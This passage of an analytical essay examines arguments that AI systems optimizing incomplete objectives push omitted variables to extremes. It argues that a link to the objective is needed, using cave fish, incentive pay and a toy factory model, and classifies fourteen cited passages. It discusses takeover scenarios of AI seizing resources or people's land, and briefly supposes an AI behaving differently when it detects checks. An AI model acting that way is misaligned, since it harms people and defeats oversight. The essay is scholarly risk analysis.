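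Separate evidence supports the energy explanation for the loss of eyes. A summary quoted in Why Evolution Is True's *why do cave fish evolve to become blind* (2017) cites a 2015 study by Moran and others as evidence that eyes and their nerve tissue use a lot of energy. An earlier paper, *Eyeless Mexican Cavefish Save Energy by Eliminating the Circadian Rhythm in Metabolism* (Moran, Softley and Warrant, 2014), compared the oxygen use of cave and surface fish swimming at the same speed. Surface fish speed up their metabolism every day, even in constant darkness. Cave fish have lost this rhythm, and so use 27% less energy than surface fish when each lives in its natural light conditions. A daily rhythm uses energy and is probably of little use where it is always dark.

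Saving energy matters only where energy is scarce, just as a budget with money left over has a shadow price of zero. *Spooky Interaction at a Distance in Cave and Surface Dwelling Electric Fishes* describes blind, pale cave fish from another group that navigate by generating electric fields, which can take up to a quarter of a fish's energy. Fish that can use this much energy probably have enough to eat, so the paper attributes the loss of their eyes and pigment to chance. That is an inference from how the fish live, and *Natural selection versus neutral mutation in the evolution of subterranean life* notes that few studies have checked whether food is scarce in the caves where eyes disappear.

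### Comparing workers and fish with AI systems

In AI training, the penalty that keeps a language model near its starting point works much like the term ½(*t*₂ − 1)² in the two-task model. Both resist changes in something that earns no reward. However, the worker returns to 1 unit of unpaid effort because they like the work, whereas the penalty preserves whatever the model did before, good or bad.

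The modest declines in the field studies are weak evidence about strong optimizers. A bonus of 40% for a day, or a quarter of a doctor's income, puts mild pressure on people who also have professional standards and limited energy. In the worked example with γ = 0.5, raising pay from 0.5 to 1 removes a third of the unpaid effort, and raising it to 2 removes the rest. Someone who had seen only the first raise might conclude that further raises would leave much of the unpaid effort in place.

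The field studies also can't supply the value of γ for a machine. Speed competes with care in a clock factory because a person has one pair of hands and gets tired. A program that can check its own work almost instantly may face hardly any trade-off between speed and care. But it may face trade-offs that people don't, for instance if checking uses up a fixed allowance of computing time. Each link therefore has to be measured separately in each system.

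Being watched also affects workers and training algorithms differently. A factory worker can guess that the manager cares about quality and might notice a decline. A training algorithm responds only to the score, so a property that engineers can see but don't score is unprotected until they intervene. The unpaid tasks that held up because a manager was watching are therefore poor evidence that unscored properties will hold up in training. They may be a better guide to how a finished AI system behaves if it can tell when people are checking its work. If so, the nursing homes' brief improvements are a reason for unannounced checks.

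The cave fish resemble a model in training more than they resemble an AI that makes plans. If the energy explanation is right, evolution can eliminate an organ as complex as the eye, without foresight, because it uses scarce energy and no longer provides a benefit. That supports the claim that training can erode unscored abilities when they take up capacity that scored abilities could use.

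## How often arguments about AI risk leave out the link

Critics of performance pay normally explain why it could harm work that the pay doesn't reward. For example, an hour that a teacher spends on test practice can't be spent on anything else. Russell's 2014 sentence about extreme values gives no reason of this kind. It goes directly from variables missing from the objective to variables at their limits, and that step fails for any variable without a link to the objective. How serious this gap is depends on what Russell meant and on how many other arguments share it.

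### Two readings of one sentence

Russell writes in *Of Myths and Moonshine* (2014) that a system optimizing a function of *n* variables, where the objective depends on only *k* of them, "will often set the remaining unconstrained variables to extreme values". In the factory, the remaining variables are the river water and the hue of the bins. Whether Russell's claim is true of them depends on what "unconstrained" means.

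Engineers often use a constraint to protect something they don't want to score. If the factory's owner had added the rule *w* ≥ 3, the program would have left 3 units of water in the river. On one reading, a variable is "unconstrained" if nobody has written down a limit to protect it, which is the case for both the water and the hue. The sentence is true on this reading, because the water still runs out when it is linked to output, whether or not anyone mentions the link, and the word "often" allows the hue to do something else.

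On the other reading, a variable is unconstrained if no constraint connects it to anything else. That excludes the water, which shares a budget with output, and leaves only the hue. The sentence is then false, because the objective doesn't affect any of the variables the sentence describes.

Textbooks use "unconstrained" in a third sense. *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* (2026) calls a whole problem unconstrained when every combination of real numbers is allowed. An absent variable in such a problem couldn't go to an extreme, because it would have no upper or lower limit.

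Russell probably intended the true reading, since in the same comment he argues that capable systems tend to gather resources, which is a link. The story of King Midas also contains a link, because his food was raw material for the gold he had asked for. But "unconstrained variables" sounds like a technical term, and a reader who takes it as one will arrive at the false reading.

"Often" is also unclear, because it could refer to variables or systems. Suppose the factory has 98 bins and we count each bin's hue as a separate variable. Only 1 of the 99 absent variables now goes to an extreme, compared with 1 of 2 before, although the factory is the same. So the share of variables that go to extremes means little until we specify which variables to count.

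The claim makes more sense if it means that many systems push at least one important variable to its limit. Russell's warning requires only one such variable, so it could hold even if links were rare. If people care about 50 omitted variables, and each independently has a 5% chance of a strong link to the objective, there is a 92% chance that at least one has such a link.

### The missing textbook theorem

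The forum exchange about *AGI is likely to be cautious* shows how the false version spreads. A commenter called Russell's sentence "a straightforward claim from optimization theory". The author couldn't find the claim in Boyd's textbook and asked where else to look. Even so, the author accepted it for classic problems, described in the exchange as a function of *N* variables with inequality constraints on some of them.

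The claim cannot be proved in that form, because an absent variable outside the constrained group could take any value. Yet the two of them eventually agreed on a claim that neither had proved.

The commenter may have been thinking of a real theorem about linear programs. If the feasible region has corners and the problem has an optimum, then at least one corner is optimal. This resembles Russell's claim but is weaker in two ways:

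- It promises only that some optimum is at a corner. In the factory, the plans (10, 0, 0) and (10, 0, 360) are both optimal corners, but every plan between them is optimal too.
- A corner of the feasible region doesn't have to put each variable at its own limit. The best plan for the factory with barges is a corner, because two constraints meet there, but its 2 units of river water are well inside the range of 0 to 10.

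The theorem also treats scored and absent variables alike, so it gives no special reason to worry about the absent ones.

### Fourteen passages

The sample below takes one passage each from well-known statements of the argument, three of Russell's works, several writings that respond to Russell's sentence, a popular illustration, and two 2026 papers on incomplete objectives. It isn't random, and a second reader might classify some passages differently. To estimate how often arguments about AI risk leave out the link, someone would need to draw books, papers and posts at random and have several people classify them separately.

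Four of the works are older and widely cited. Omohundro's *The Basic AI Drives* (2008) is an early statement of the resource argument that Benson-Tilsen and Soares formalized. Yudkowsky's book chapter *Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk* (2008) contains a well-known sentence about an AI that neither loves nor hates people but could use their atoms. Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) brought such arguments to a wide audience. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), by Amodei, Olah and colleagues, introduced many machine-learning researchers to the problem of side effects.

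The Future of Life Institute's *Artificial Intelligence King Midas Problem* gives the popular illustration, and Russell's 2019 book *Human Compatible* gives an example from social media.

In the table, "stated" means the passage explains how changing the omitted variable would help achieve the objective. "Implied" means a reader can see the link in the example. "Missing" means the passage goes from a gap in the objective to an extreme or disastrous result with neither an explanation nor an example that shows the link.

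| Source | Wording or claim | Link | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Omohundro, 2008 | "Almost any goal can be better accomplished by having more of these resources" | Stated | Matter and energy help with nearly any goal |
| Yudkowsky, 2008 | "you are made out of atoms which it can use for something else" | Stated | People's bodies are raw material |
| Bostrom, 2014 | "human beings consist of useful resources" | Stated | People's bodies are raw material |
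| Russell, 2014 | "will often set the remaining unconstrained variables to extreme values" | Missing | Absence is the only reason given |
| Arbital, 2016 | "tends to set all unconstrained aspects of the solution to extreme values" | Missing | Absence is the only reason given |
| Amodei and colleagues, 2016 | Major disruption is possible "if doing so provides even a tiny advantage" | Stated | The disruption has to help with the task |
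| Russell, 2019 | "People with more extreme political views tend to be more predictable" | Stated | Predictable users click more |
| Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021 | Every attribute uses some of a shared budget | Stated | Cutting one attribute pays for another |
| *dangerous optimisation includes variance minimisation* | "the more benefit it gets from strong control over the universe" | Stated | Control helps the AI reach unusual targets |
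| Russell, 2022 | "All that is needed to assure catastrophe" is a competent machine and imperfectly specified preferences | Missing | A flawed objective is enough by itself |
| Future of Life Institute | A household robot that finds no meat cooks the cat | Implied | The cat is a source of protein |
| Comment on *AGI is likely to be cautious* | "a straightforward claim from optimization theory" | Missing | Treats Russell's sentence as a known result |
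| Neth, 2026 | Happiness and beauty draw on one budget | Stated | Less beauty allows more happiness |
| Marklund and colleagues, 2026 | A superintelligent robot with a random reward rearranges the world | Implied | The rearranging affects things people need |

Eight passages state the link, two imply it and four leave it out. Even if the sample were random, 4 out of 14 would be compatible with a true omission rate from about 8% to 58%. The four omissions are also closely related, since one is Russell's sentence, another paraphrases it, a third defends it, and the fourth is from a later essay by Russell. They are better evidence that one wording has been influential than that the whole field makes this mistake.

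Three of the four have a link nearby. Russell's 2014 comment mentions gathering resources. Arbital follows its paraphrase with the example of smiles shrunk so that more can exist. In the 2022 essay, Russell soon adds that machines may take preemptive steps to ensure they achieve their objectives. Russell's *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control* lists such steps, including acquiring resources and defending against interference. If we classified whole arguments instead of single sentences, only the forum comment would lack a link.

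The wording still matters because people repeat sentences out of context. Arbital's paraphrase, for example, replaces Russell's "often" with a tendency that applies to "all" the unconstrained aspects of a solution.

Arbital explains more carefully that the AI makes tiny smiles because the score systematically favors small ones, not just because "smile" covers many things and the AI happened to pick an odd one. But if left-facing and right-facing smiles take the same material and score the same, the AI's choice between them is arbitrary.

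### Links that are stated but weak or uncertain

Naming a link doesn't show that it is strong. At about 50 kilograms each, 8 billion people have a total mass of 4 × 10<sup>11</sup> kilograms, or about 7 parts in 100 trillion of Earth's mass. An AI collecting atoms would gain almost nothing by using people's bodies. Bostrom adds that people depend on many other local resources to survive. This link is much stronger, because an AI could kill everyone by taking the land, water and sunlight they need, even if it had no use for their bodies.

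Amodei and colleagues predict harm only when the link is present. In their example, a robot earns a reward for moving a box across a room, and a vase stands in its path. Because the reward covers only the box, the robot will probably knock over the vase. They also warn of major disruption, but only if the disruption helps with the task, so a vase in the far corner of the room would be safe from a robot that took the direct route.

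They also expect side effects to be bad on average because the existing state of the environment may reflect what people want, as Shah and colleagues later argued too. This premise is separate from the link, which explains why the robot changes something but not why the change is probably for the worse.

In *Human Compatible*, the link is Russell's empirical claim that people with extreme political views are more predictable. He describes social-media algorithms that choose items to maximize the chance that a user will click, an objective that doesn't include the user's political views. He argues that an algorithm can get more clicks by making users more predictable, so it learns to shift them toward extremes.

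In a simple model of this, a user's views *v* run from −10 on the left to 10 on the right, and the chance of a click is 10% plus 0.1% × *v*². That chance is 10% for a centrist and 20% at either end. Moving a user from 3 to 4 raises it from 10.9% to 11.6%, and so does moving one from −3 to −4. The algorithm therefore gets more clicks by pushing users on each side further out, just as the program drained or filled the river depending on where it started.

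Russell allows that there may be articles that committed centrists reliably click on, but finds it hard to imagine what they would be. If such articles exist, centrists could be as predictable as anyone else, and the algorithm could increase clicks by keeping them in the center. So which way the algorithm pushes people depends on what they click. *Human Compatible* lists the resurgence of fascism among the consequences of these algorithms. *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control* suggests only that the effect may be contributing to polarization and extremism. The argument from clicks can support this weaker claim, but the stronger one would need data on users' views over time.

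In the Future of Life Institute's example of a robot that cooks the cat, the link exists only because the owner has forgotten to buy meat. If there were a chicken in the fridge, more meat would have a shadow price of zero, and the robot would not need the cat. An owner could watch the robot cook safely for years, as long as there was always meat in the fridge.

Another of Arbital's examples is that maximizing human safety would drive human freedom to zero. The implied link is that free people take risks. This is convincing for the freedom to climb mountains, but the freedom to leave a burning building or report a gas leak makes people safer. A plan that maximized safety would probably remove many freedoms and keep others. The result would be grim, but freedom would not fall to zero unless the optimizer could provide the same safety without people's help.

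### From "indifferent" to "harmless"

The opposite mistake is to conclude that an AI will leave people alone because it doesn't care about them. This argument also leaves out the link. The factory program drains the river even though the river isn't in its objective.

The critics whom Benson-Tilsen and Soares set out to answer reportedly made this mistake, as did the optimists who thought the size of the solar system would protect Earth. Both descriptions come from opponents, and people often simplify an argument they are about to rebut. Comparing how common the two mistakes are would therefore require finding the optimists' own words.

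A commenter on *AGI is likely to be cautious* argued that AI models won't develop "complex hostile subsystems" unless training rewards them for doing so. This may be true, but the factory program isn't hostile to the river, so the argument doesn't rule out harm from an AI that simply has a use for what people need.

The same discussion contains a better case for safety, which relies on removing links. In this proposal, separate agents would each do one small part of making paperclips, such as cutting a wire, folding a clip or packing a box. Each agent would have a time limit and forget everything afterward. An agent that scores points only for cutting the wire in front of it during the next minute would gain almost nothing from using a river.

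As evidence, the commenter noted that reliable web services already use programs that keep no memory between requests. Another commenter doubted that developers would keep such limits if they made AI less capable, and wasn't sure that most valuable work could be divided this way. The reliability of web services is also limited evidence about agents that search for new plans. But the proposal does change the right thing, because it would protect the river by making the water useless to each agent, without anyone having to teach the agents to value rivers.

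Indifference can also cause damage that serves no goal. The Future of Life Institute describes a robot vacuum cleaner that simply follows a procedure. If a kitten leaves a mess on the carpet, the robot smears it all over the living room. The robot has no goals of its own, and it spreads the mess because its procedure takes it over that part of the carpet.

### What the missing premise changes

Russell's 2014 warning needs one more premise, that at least one omitted variable people care about is linked to the objective strongly enough to be pushed to its limit, and that this limit is bad. With that premise, the conclusion that the result "may be highly undesirable" stands. Because the danger comes from these links and not from absence alone, designers don't have to give every omission the same attention. They can begin with the variables that the system could use, that could get in its way,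 or that its actions will affect as it pursues the objective.

Arbital argues more broadly that builders of powerful AI must give it goals that cover everything people care about, limit how hard it optimizes, limit its impact, or find another way to avoid the problem. If only linked variables are at risk, the goals would have to cover only those, but new plans create new links. For example, if the factory program finds that dark bins absorb more sunlight and dry the ore faster, the color of the bins will begin to affect output.

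Arbital similarly warns that an agent with more options may switch from ordinary solutions to extreme ones. For a program with a short, fixed list of actions, an engineer could check the links and leave out the variables that have none. Nobody could list in advance all the actions of an agent that keeps inventing new kinds, so Arbital's advice still mostly applies to the powerful systems it is about.

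Arbital also describes how the search for a plan can itself produce an extreme result. Suppose an agent accepts any plan that is at least 99.9% as good as the target, but the part of it that proposes plans tries to use as little disk space as possible. The first plan it proposes might be to flood the room, because that plan is short. The main objective doesn't favor flooding the room over filling the cauldron neatly, but the search for short plans does. This argument needs evidence that some stage of the search favors one value of the variable over another.

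Leaving out the link weakens the 2022 essay the most. An incomplete objective would "assure" catastrophe only if four things were certain: the objective omits something important, the omitted thing has a strong link, its limit is catastrophic, and people can't intervene in time. If, for illustration, each had an 80% chance given the ones before it, the chance of all four would be about 41%.

Russell also argues that we have very little chance of specifying objectives so well that a more capable machine is guaranteed to benefit us. That is plausible, but the lack of a guaranteed good outcome doesn't guarantee a bad one. Russell's main recommendation doesn't depend on a bad outcome being certain. He argues that deploying machines with fixed objectives is irrational when there is a "significant possibility" that those objectives differ from ours, and he proposes machines that are uncertain about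 what people want. A 41% chance of catastrophe would be more than enough reason to consider his proposal.

The forum comment's claim depends on an assumption that Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell make, that every omitted attribute uses part of a budget and the objective can always benefit from more of that budget. With this assumption, the claim follows from optimization theory in a few lines. The derivation cannot establish that a real AI system has such an objective and optimizes it hard enough for the claim to apply, which is the step Pope questioned in the case of GPT-3.
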